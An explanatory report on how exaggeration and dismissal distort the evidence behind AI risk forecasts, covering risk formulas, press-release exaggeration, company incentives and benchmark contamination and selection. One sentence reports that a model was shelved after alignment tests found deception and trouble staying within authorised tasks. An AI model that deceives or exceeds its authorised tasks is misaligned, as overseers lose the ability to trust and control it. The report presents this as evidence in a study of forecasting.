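# How hype and counter-hype distort the evidence behind AI risk forecasts

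## What AI risk forecasts are built from, and what hype and counter-hype mean

An AI risk forecast is an estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a particular harm, how large the harm would be and when it might come. Some of these harms, such as AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks, already happen. Others, such as an epidemic engineered with AI help or AI systems escaping human control, have never happened. Governments use the forecasts to decide what to regulate, AI companies to decide what to release, and funders to decide which research to pay for. Forecasters have few past cases to count, so they work from indirect evidence: test scores, demonstrations, surveys of experts, reports of incidents and comparisons with earlier technologies.

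The evidence behind AI risk forecasts reaches forecasters through people, who may exaggerate or dismiss what AI can do. A company may describe a product as more capable than its tests show, while a critic may call the same product useless on equally weak evidence. Either claim can end up in a forecast, where it looks like any other input.

### Three steps from capability to harm

Most of these forecasts pass through three questions, even when their makers never write them down. What can AI systems do? How widely will people use them, and for what? How likely is harm, given that use? Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, bring over methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and spacecraft, where the worst accidents are too rare to count. For deliberate misuse they give a simplified formula:

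P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

As an invented example, if a dangerous capability has a 50% chance of existing within five years, a 20% chance of then being misused, and a 10% chance of causing serious harm if misused, the forecast is a 1% chance of serious harm. Real forecasts are harder to calculate because the steps affect each other (a capability that is cheap to use is also easier to misuse) and misuse may have many chances to occur.

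Forecasts of recurring harm need a yearly rate. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI multiply four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To use invented figures, a hundred groups that each try ten times a year, succeed one time in twenty and do $200,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $10 million a year. The researchers first estimate this total for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Experts then judge how far a model with a given test score would raise each of the four quantities. This increase is the uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with AI help than without it.

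Their companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), contains nine such models of cyberattacks, and the estimates suggest that AI increases the speed, reach and success of attacks. These are modelled figures, however, and their weak point is the conversion from test scores to real attacks. Even if a score is exact, the expert who converts it into an attacker's odds of success relies partly on a general impression of how good AI is, which hype and counter-hype can distort.

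### The evidence at each step

For the first step, forecasters rely mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers score and compare AI systems. They also use demonstrations, expert surveys, trends in computing power, and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Wisakanto and colleagues note that such tests show only a system's minimum capability, since a tester who fails to get a result cannot rule out that a better prompt would have got it. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international bodies, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that pre-release scores often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness, because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. They call this the evaluation gap. The same score can therefore understate what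 a determined attacker could extract from a system and overstate what an ordinary office will get from it.

Use looks easier to measure because users can be counted. Bengio and colleagues estimate that leading AI systems have at least 700 million weekly users, with over half the population using them in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But a count of users can't be used to tell how many of them are criminals, or how fast the rest will change the way they work. Forecasters estimate that speed from past cases, and their results depend heavily on which cases they pick. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research institute RAND, gives a slow example and a fast one. Factories in the United States took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity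 to show productivity gains across the sector, whereas the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. The two figures measure different things, because people can sign up for a tool without becoming more productive.

Evidence on harm is the scarcest. Bengio and colleagues find robust data for some risks, such as AI-generated media and weaknesses in computer security, but for others researchers depend on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Murray and colleagues describe the same shortage, though they note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years at least sets an upper limit on that risk. Where such data are missing, forecasters rely on incident reports, expert judgement and uplift studies, which compare people with and without AI help.

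Because the steps can be years apart, it matters which one a forecast is about. A capability forecast predicts what an AI system will be able to do in a test or trial. A deployment forecast predicts when a capability will be widely used or have a measurable effect on society. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that does most economically valuable work as well as people, by 2030, and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both may be right, because the first forecast is about capability and the second is about deployment. A reader who misses this difference will think the researcher is exaggerating or the economist is complacent.

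### What counts as hype

Hype is a claim about AI that goes further than the evidence available at the time supports, and counter-hype is a dismissal of AI capability or risk that does the same. Later events do not change whether a statement counts as either.

Whether a forecast is hype depends on the evidence behind it when it was made, not on whether it comes true. If a forecaster has good reasons to give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast wasn't hype, since events with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten. But if a firm's system passes three trials out of twenty and the firm announces that it will replace a whole profession in two years, the announcement is hype even if an unforeseen discovery makes it true. That luck gives nobody a reason to trust the firm's next announcement. Outcomes are still useful when there are many of them, because if nearly all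 of a hundred claims from one source miss in the same direction, the source was probably overstating its evidence.

A claim can overstate confidence as well as content. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats this as central, arguing that hype thrives on uncertainty and creates an illusion of certainty about the future. For example, the evidence may support "this system may match doctors within ten years" but not "this system will match doctors within ten years."

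Other writers define hype differently. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, counts as AI hype any claim not supported by reproducible experiments or by rigorous theory, meaning theory derivable from mathematics or statistics. That standard is sensible for statements about existing products but too strict for forecasts. Nobody can run an experiment today on what will happen in 2035, so a careful 20% estimate would count as hype along with a sales pitch. The philosopher Adriana Placani's definition, quoted in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), covers only the "overinflation of AI capabilities and performance" and so leaves out excessive dismissal.

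The philosopher Kristen Intemann argues in *Understanding the Problem of “Hype”* (2022) that judging whether a claim exceeds its evidence requires first deciding how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how serious the consequences of being wrong would be. Her example is Patricia Hunt, a biologist who in 1998 noticed damage to the eggs of laboratory mice and traced it to bisphenol A, a chemical leaching from their plastic cages. Hunt warned the public when the evidence was still slight, and industry representatives called her an alarmist. Intemann replies that where babies' health is at stake, it is reasonable to require little evidence before warning the public.

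The point is strong against flat statements, but stating probabilities removes much of its force. Hunt could have said that the chance of harm to infants was small but real, and that even a small chance was reason enough to change the bottles. The first claim depends on evidence and the second on values, and only the first can be hype. Values still affect which studies a forecaster chooses to look at, so the separation is never perfect.

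### Exaggerated danger

Intemann uses "hype" for exaggerated benefits and "alarmism" for exaggerated danger. Here "hype" covers both, because an inflated claim about what AI can do will raise a forecaster's estimate of danger whether the speaker meant to attract investors or to frighten a parliament.

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic and warned that humanity might not survive the next five years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance of extinction within about ten years at 10%. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, dismissed the warnings as "criti-hype", by which he means self-criticism that advertises the power of the product. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, by Belshaw, credits the word to the technology scholar Lee Vinsel. Jones fairly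 complains that journalists repeated round numbers without asking what they were based on. But the fact that a company might profit from a warning does not show whether the warning is true, and a month is too short to tell whether a ten-year forecast has failed.

Jones also writes that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of better AI systems. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had described one of its models as instrumental in creating itself, according to Sarma and colleagues. A company's remark about its own product is weak evidence, and what OpenAI described falls far short of a runaway process, but it is still some evidence.

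In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus grants that AI already does harm, and sorts Coxon's statements into those that are true, speculative or outside his expertise. Assessing each claim separately is the right procedure, but the headline is much stronger than that assessment, since it amounts to a zero probability that AI will kill all humans by 2030.

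Counter-hype begins when "nobody has shown this" turns into "this is impossible". A person who only doubts that a test establishes some ability is making a claim about the test, and may be right. In *AI Hype vs AI Hype Hype*, the mathematician David Bachman reports that in his academic circles he meets calls to resist hype far more often than hype. He is describing only the people he knows, but his experience suggests that a forecaster's surroundings affect whether they notice hype or counter-hype.

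### The price of early and late alarms

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an evidence dilemma. If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Sarma and colleagues argue that premature rules favour large firms that can afford to comply, and that money spent on speculative dangers is unavailable for present ones. If the alarm comes late, they add, dangerous systems will be in use without safeguards, and there will be no time to set up measures that take years, such as retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance.

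False alarms also cause harm. In 1995, as Intemann recounts, news agencies reported that 60 million Americans on a common type of blood-pressure drug might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60%. The danger applied mainly to people with existing heart disease, and the studies had looked at unusually high doses of short-acting versions. Some patients stopped taking their medicine. False alarms can damage trust too. According to *Below the Surface* (2026), people become disappointed with science as a whole when announced revolutions never arrive, and those who have stopped listening will miss the warning that turns out to be right.

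A planner needs to know whether the time left is longer than the time preparation takes, and a forecast biased toward early or late dates is a bad guide to that. Erring early is not always safer. Sarma and colleagues point out that the argument for erring early, taken far enough, justifies almost any expense.

### Measuring which way forecasts lean

Bias pushes forecasts in one direction, while noise makes some too high and others too low. Averaging many forecasts reduces noise but not bias. Within a single forecast, errors in opposite directions can also cancel. In the invented 1% example, a forecaster who sets one step too high by half and another too low by a third still arrives at 1%. If enthusiasm raises all three steps by half, to 75%, 30% and 15%, the result is 3.4%, more than three times too high, though none of the three numbers looks outlandish. Adding more forecasts may not help.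 Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors can be correlated, and twenty estimates from one social circle may carry little more information than one.

A convenient measure of timing errors is the waiting-time ratio, which is the actual wait for an event divided by the predicted wait. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late. For example, a company that promises something in two years and takes six has a ratio of 3, while a panel of experts that expects something in ten years and sees it in two has a ratio of 0.2.

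| Forecaster | Predicted wait | Actual wait | Ratio | Natural logarithm of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 2 years | 6 years | 3 | 1.10 |
| Panel | 10 years | 2 years | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Plain average | | | 1.6 | −0.26 |

The plain average of the ratios is misleading because it gives too much weight to early forecasts, whose ratios have no upper limit, while ratios for late forecasts lie between 0 and 1. A forecast three times too early and one three times too late should balance, but their ratios, 3 and 1/3, average 1.67. The average here is 1.6, which makes forecasts appear to run early. Dividing predicted wait by actual wait instead gives 1/3 for the company and 5 for the panel, an average of 2.67, which makes forecasts appear to run late.

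Logarithms fix both faults because they put "three times too early" and "three times too late" at equal distances on either side of zero. The logarithms in the table average −0.26, which converts back to about 0.77. This is the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product, here √0.6. By this measure, the forecast dates were too late on average. Dividing the other way gives 1/0.77, or 1.29, and the same conclusion. The logarithmic scale assumes that errors matter in proportion to the length of the forecast, so a one-year error on a two-year forecast counts as much as a five-year error on a ten-year one. Someone who cares about calendar years can subtract the dates instead. The company's event came four years after its predicted date and the panel's came eight years before, so on average the events came two years sooner than predicted.

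Two forecasts are too few to establish a general bias. Each of these ratios lies a factor of nearly four from their geometric mean, so the noise is much larger than the bias. The two forecasts may also not be comparable, if the company was forecasting deployment and the panel was forecasting capability.

If an event has not happened yet, the ratio is only a minimum. If the company were still waiting after five years, its ratio would be at least 2.5. Leaving such cases out removes mostly forecasts that were too early, which makes forecasters' predicted dates look later, relative to events, than they really are. Warnings can also change what they predict. If a warning leads to safeguards that prevent the harm, its ratio grows every year, even though the forecaster may have been right.

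## Why companies, media and critics overstate or dismiss

A claim about AI usually passes through several people before it reaches a forecaster. Researchers publish a paper or a company announces a product, a press office writes a press release, journalists report it, and readers share the story on social media. People at each stage can gain by going a little further than the evidence supports, and they rarely need to lie to do it.

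### Papers and products

Researchers and developers compete for funding that arrives quickly, from funders who expect quick results. According to Thais, private investment in AI reached about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 figure. Thais describes a "novelty trap" in which people gain by exaggerating the speed and originality of their work and playing down its problems with safety and reliability. Exaggeration can also help companies sell products. Thais cites the Chinese company Baidu, which cheated on a well-known image-recognition benchmark while looking for impressive results to use in its marketing.

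The language of research papers has grown stronger too. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) counts sensational words in the abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. The rate rose from 1.10 per hundred words in 2015 to 1.69 in 2024, much faster than in papers outside machine learning, and the gap widened after chatbots that can rewrite prose became available in late 2022. A word count can't show that the claims outran the results, since the field also made real advances. But anyone who judges progress by skimming abstracts now reads stronger wording than a decade ago.

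### The press release

The best measurements of how claims become exaggerated between a paper and the news come from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 resulting news stories, against the papers behind them. They looked for three kinds of exaggeration: stronger advice than the paper gave, stronger claims of cause and effect from studies that had found only a correlation, and conclusions about people from research on animals or cells. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine might increase cancer risk" ranks below "drinking wine increases cancer risk".

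In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work on 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. This table shows both sets of results.

| Type of exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | News that exaggerated after such a release | News that exaggerated after other releases | Odds ratio |
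|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 |
| Cause and effect | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Cause and effect | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 |
| Animals to people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |
| Animals to people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 |

For causal claims in 2011, the odds of an exaggerated story were 81 to 19 after an exaggerated press release and 18 to 82 after any other, an odds ratio of about 20. Based on the counts, roughly seven in ten of the stories that exaggerated a causal claim followed a release that had already done so. Journalists added some exaggeration of their own, but less than their reputation suggests.

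The result for advice did not hold up, probably because the category was faulty. Bratton and colleagues point out that a press officer who adds a warning not to eat too much chocolate counts as exaggerating if the paper never mentioned it. The other two results are strong, but they are correlations, and some papers may lead press officers and journalists to make the same mistake. Adams, Challenger and colleagues tested this in *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial of 312 press releases. Some releases kept their original wording, while others got headlines and claims that fitted the evidence, an explicit caveat about cause and effect, or both. Bratton and colleagues report a similar pattern.

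Using the paper as a baseline also hides any exaggeration in the paper itself. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* analysed 41 medical trials and found "spin", wording that flattered the treatment under test, in 17 abstracts. In 16 of those cases, the press release and the news repeated it. Only three of the 24 abstracts without spin led to a press release with spin. The true rate of exaggeration is therefore probably higher than the table shows.

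Universities seem to gain little from exaggerating their press releases. In 2011, news outlets covered 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims and 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Exaggerated releases got more coverage in all six comparisons across the two studies, by 1 to 12 percentage points, and a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found them about 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. A small advantage is possible, but a large one is unlikely. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) found no clear advantage for exaggerated releases from journals either, and no loss of coverage when a release included caveats. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility on scientists, who approve the releases, and on a culture of competition between universities.

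### AI in the news and on social media

In 2018, Reuters Institute researchers examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Rasmus Nielsen, then the institute's director, wrote in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that reporting often takes industry claims at face value. Company announcements give journalists with little time a finished story and give the company free publicity.

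Coverage since then looks more mixed. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes an analysis of AI reporting in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. The reporting was more critical than the researchers' field had assumed. Neither study traced individual claims back to a paper to compare their strength, so we can't assume the health figures apply to AI. AI companies often announce results without a peer-reviewed paper, which leaves journalists with less to check.

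Social media reward attention, and posts seldom have room for the reasoning behind a number. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation from Anthropic set off that month's warnings, posted that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had 24 million views two days later, when the news site Zeteo gathered the responses. The headline of Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) described nine experts "Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had given a serious but vaguer warning. He wrote that he didn't know what probability he put on literal extinction, and that there were many ways AI could go poorly for humanity.

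Many readers now learn about scientific papers through chatbot summaries. Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee analysed almost 5,000 chatbot summaries of scientific studies and found that most models consistently drew broader conclusions than the original texts did. The press release, *Prominent chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings, study shows* (2025), leads with the top of the range, "up to 73% of cases". Newer models did worse than older ones, and asking for accuracy made the problem worse. Chatbots have changed a lot since then, so a forecaster who relies on summaries should check how well a current model summarises a few papers they have read.

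### One claim, counted several times

Repetition can mislead a forecaster even when nobody exaggerates. In the 2011 health sample, a press release that reached the news typically led to about three stories. Suppose a forecaster gives some AI capability a 20% chance of arriving within two years, or odds of 1 to 4. A company then announces a result that is twice as likely if the capability will arrive in that time than if it won't. The odds should double to 2 to 4, or 33%. If the forecaster reads three stories about the announcement and treats each as separate evidence, the odds double three times, to 8 to 4, or 67%. Forecasters can avoid this error by tracing each story to its origin and counting that origin once.

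Critical stories multiply in the same way. One failed trial can supply a month of columns.

### What critics gain

Critics also have audiences, and a columnist whose readers come for scorn of Silicon Valley risks losing them by reporting that a product works. *Tech Criticism and Its Discontents*, an essay in Nieman Reports, faults the criticism that major outlets promote for its unexamined assumptions and notes that contrarian views draw clicks.

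Professional identity can also give critics a stake in the debate. Sarma and colleagues cite the AI scientist Yann LeCun both as a critic who thinks current systems lack a model of the world and as the proposer of a different architecture. His alternative doesn't make the criticism wrong, and he may have proposed it because he believed the criticism. Still, a researcher in that position gains standing if the dominant approach stalls, much as a company gains if that approach succeeds.

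Predicting failure is also fairly safe. If a feat has a 10% chance of happening in any given year, someone who knows nothing about the subject and predicts every January that it won't happen that year has a 59% chance of being right five years in a row. Formal scoring barely separates this person from an informed forecaster. A common rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Under that rule, a forecast of 0% has an average penalty of 0.10 a year, and a perfectly informed forecast of 10% has an average penalty of 0.09.

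Advice to organisations has the same slant. *Cutting Through the AI Hype* (Coyne, 2026), a January brief for public service bodies, places AI near the peak of hype and compares it with the internet bubble of the late 1990s. Coyne suggests sensible questions for buyers, such as whether independent evaluations exist. But nobody can identify a peak until after it has passed, and the internet kept spreading after the crash. Managers also have a reason to dismiss AI, because they will have to explain spending money on a useless tool but probably won't have to explain ignoring a useful one.

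### Is danger a sales pitch?

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Jones used "criti-hype" for this kind of self-advertisement, but Lee Vinsel, who introduced the word in 2021, used it more broadly. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) explains that Vinsel meant criticism that both needs and feeds the hype around a technology, and that the critics can be outsiders who believe the marketing. It gives the example of software that supposedly reads emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which presumes that the software works, until campaigners drew attention to harm it was already causing.

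*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) argues that AI companies benefit from talk of extinction, which brings them publicity, investment, influence over legislators, and less attention to copyright and surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has explained why warnings might persuade better than boasts. In a 2024 essay quoted in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), he wrote that AI companies praising the technology's benefits "can come off like propagandists".

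David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, accuses the companies of regulatory capture, or shaping the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In September 2026 Amodei called for slower AI development and proposed a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, and that he argued for product liability rather than a system of approvals. CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, quotes him as saying that fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

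People who want more regulation share part of this suspicion. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei asked for a slowdown while his company was ahead, preparing to go public and describing a $30 trillion market, but allows that his concern may be genuine. *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

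Even if technology executives have a motive to warn about AI, that doesn't show that the warnings bring them the supposed benefits. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this distinction. It concludes that executives probably owe their prominence to the power and money they already had, and adds that talk of extinction strengthens the case for regulating companies now. Critics have also accused Elon Musk of using the danger as marketing. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before that accusation, but this shows only that his concern came first. A 2016 paper on AI safety that Amodei wrote with the researcher Paul Christiano and others is better evidence against the marketing charge, because it came years before Anthropic existed. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic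 researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Actions that someone merely selling a product would avoid are better evidence of sincerity than statements. Coxon spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, then resigned, accused both of "gambling with our lives" and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." His resignation is stronger evidence than his denial, since anyone staging a stunt would also deny it. He gave up a job at a company about to go public, though perhaps not shares he already owned, and companies rarely advertise themselves as irresponsible. Hubinger, who gave the 10% estimate of extinction, replied that Coxon was correct. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, highlighted Hubinger's admission that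 Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Another employee, Drake Thomas, said he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of survival, and Zeteo asked whether he would still do so once the share sale brought in billions. His offer is weak evidence unless he has to act on it.

Signing a statement also requires little sacrifice. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement doesn't commit any company to slowing down, and a slowdown that binds everyone would leave the leading companies ahead. But the number of signatures is evidence that many employees outside public relations share the worry.

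Holding back a product is a harder test, and close to what Sacks asked for. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model in September 2026 after it fell short in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The reported faults, including deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, make poor advertising, and the company lost a planned release. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a less clear case. The company restricted it in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, but calling a model too dangerous to sell can also advertise it. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic lost little by the delay, because it launched a model of the same class for general use two months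 after the restriction.

Together, these cases show that some insiders believe the danger is real, so the warnings are very unlikely to be only marketing, though companies may still profit from them. The 10% estimate could still be wrong, because sincere people who work together can share a mistake.

### Models the public cannot see

Companies also have reasons to say less than they know, because rivals can learn from an announcement and regulators may start asking questions. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to sound sensible. Sarma and colleagues note that companies own the most informative data on how much AI is speeding up AI research, such as internal productivity figures, and that rapid progress could happen inside a laboratory before outsiders see any product.

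The gap between a company's best internal and public models depends on how long it holds models back. One common measure of progress is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues cite a doubling time of roughly seven months. If that rate holds and the best internal model is L months ahead of the best public one, its time horizon is longer by a factor of 2^(L/7). A four-month lead makes the time horizon about 1.5 times as long, and a seven-month lead doubles it.

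If companies release models after a constant delay, public models lag behind the best internal ones but improve at the same rate. Changing the delay distorts the apparent rate of progress. If companies cut it from six months to two over a year, the public sees sixteen months of progress in twelve and may conclude that AI has sped up. If they lengthen it, as a company with stricter safety reviews might, progress appears to slow even if internal work continues at the same pace.

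Secrecy doesn't justify adding an arbitrary amount to every forecast, however. Outsiders can't check an executive's hints about an impressive internal model, and Sarma and colleagues warn that much of the evidence on AI's role in research comes from laboratory staff with reasons to emphasise that role. Release dates, and the dates when companies say they finished training, are a better basis for estimating the delay between training and release.

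### Forecasts that attract money

Some forecasts help to bring about what they predict. An optimistic forecast attracts funding and talented people, which can speed up development, while a pessimistic one can drive funding and people away. The standard example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the steady improvement in computer chips. The American semiconductor industry then built its planning around it. Sarma and colleagues quote Gordon Moore calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it did not improve its chips at the predicted rate.

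Hype can raise money that helps a prediction come true, which makes a successful prediction harder to interpret. Suppose a company says without good evidence that it will build some system in three years, raises $10 billion on the strength of the claim and then builds it. The claim was still hype when the company made it. But a forecaster who dismissed it on technical grounds, without asking what the money might buy, would have been wrong about the date.

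Hype also weakens investment as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate capital spending among the more robust signals of where AI is heading because investors have their own money at stake, though they acknowledge that markets can be irrational. If investors spend because they have read the same optimistic forecasts, their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. It still buys computing power, which can bring a capability closer, so a forecaster can count the chips and data centres as a cause of progress without treating investors' enthusiasm as additional evidence.

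## How benchmark scores mislead in both directions

Benchmark scores are easier to check than press releases, because anyone with the questions and access to the model can in principle rerun the test, but they can still overstate or understate what a model can do. A score depends on which questions the testers chose, whether those questions were in the model's training data, how much computing power the model used and how many other attempts went unreported. Some of these factors raise the score and others lower it, so one score can contain errors in both directions.

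### Questions the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It usually happens by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, and many benchmarks are online.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from a real fault in one of 12 open-source programs, and the model must repair it without seeing the tests that check the repair. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, and it was the standard measure of coding ability until OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original human repair or exact details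 of the problem. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could recite both when given only a task's identification number.

It is harder to know how much this raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the setting from a later version of the software. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, so memory could have added about as much to the score as the previous six months of apparent progress, when the best published score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. That is only a rough guide, since a model could guess some of these details, and could also remember the answers to ordinary tasks.

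OpenAI found milder contamination in SWE-bench Pro, the replacement it recommends, where no model could recite a complete repair.

### Favourable settings and favourable tests

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's score on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every other available model scored below 2%, while o3 could score over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power used for each answer. On 18 April 2025 Epoch published its own test of the publicly released o3, which scored about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

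BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report, gives several reasons for the gap between OpenAI's and Epoch's scores. The released version used less computing power, Epoch's set-up probably differed from OpenAI's, and Epoch used a newer version of the problems. OpenAI's December results also included a lower score, which matched what Epoch found. A member of Epoch's team wrote in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that the public could not get the higher performance from the model.

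Both figures were probably right. The 25% showed what AI could do at any price in December 2024, and the 10% showed what customers would be able to do. Chen had named the setting, so the hype came from people who repeated the 25% without it, which made the coming product's score look two and a half times as high as it was.

OpenAI had also paid for FrontierMath, but the public learned this only on the day of the o3 announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding, and Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* admits that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about it. The arrangement was bad practice, but OpenAI's lower score matched Epoch's, which is some evidence that the arrangement didn't inflate the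 result.

A company can also mislead with accurate numbers by choosing which test to put first. In autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* shows that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests but trailed Fable 164 to 167 on the programming tests. OpenAI could truthfully advertise the mathematics result and Anthropic the programming result.

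### Publishing the best of several attempts

Suppose a company builds ten variants of a model, all with a true score of 1,200, and the test measures each one with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant is as likely to score too low as too high, so the chance that all ten score too low is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand. The highest score will therefore almost certainly be too high. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true score, or about 1,215. If the company publishes only that score, the model will look about 15 points better than it is.

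The advantage grows slowly with the number of attempts. It is about 6 points for two variants, 20 for 27 and 22 for fifty.

The 15 points shrink if the variants' errors overlap. Variants of one model tend to fail the same questions, so an easy set of questions raises all their scores together and leaves less to gain from choosing among them. If the variants share a fraction ρ of the error variance, the 15 points are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured ρ for five variants of a small open model. It was 0.46 for a hypothetical draw of new questions and 0.92 for a draw of new subjects, which would cut the 15 points to about 11 and 4 respectively. They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In 391 pairs, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance,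 even assuming nobody had selected among variants.

The most disputed ranking is Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many variants in private and published only one. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. To measure the effect of chance, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

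Each of those scores had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of about 10, as in the invented example. A 17-point gap between two copies is therefore normal chance variation, as LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out. But a company that could drop the lower score would still have benefited from that variation.

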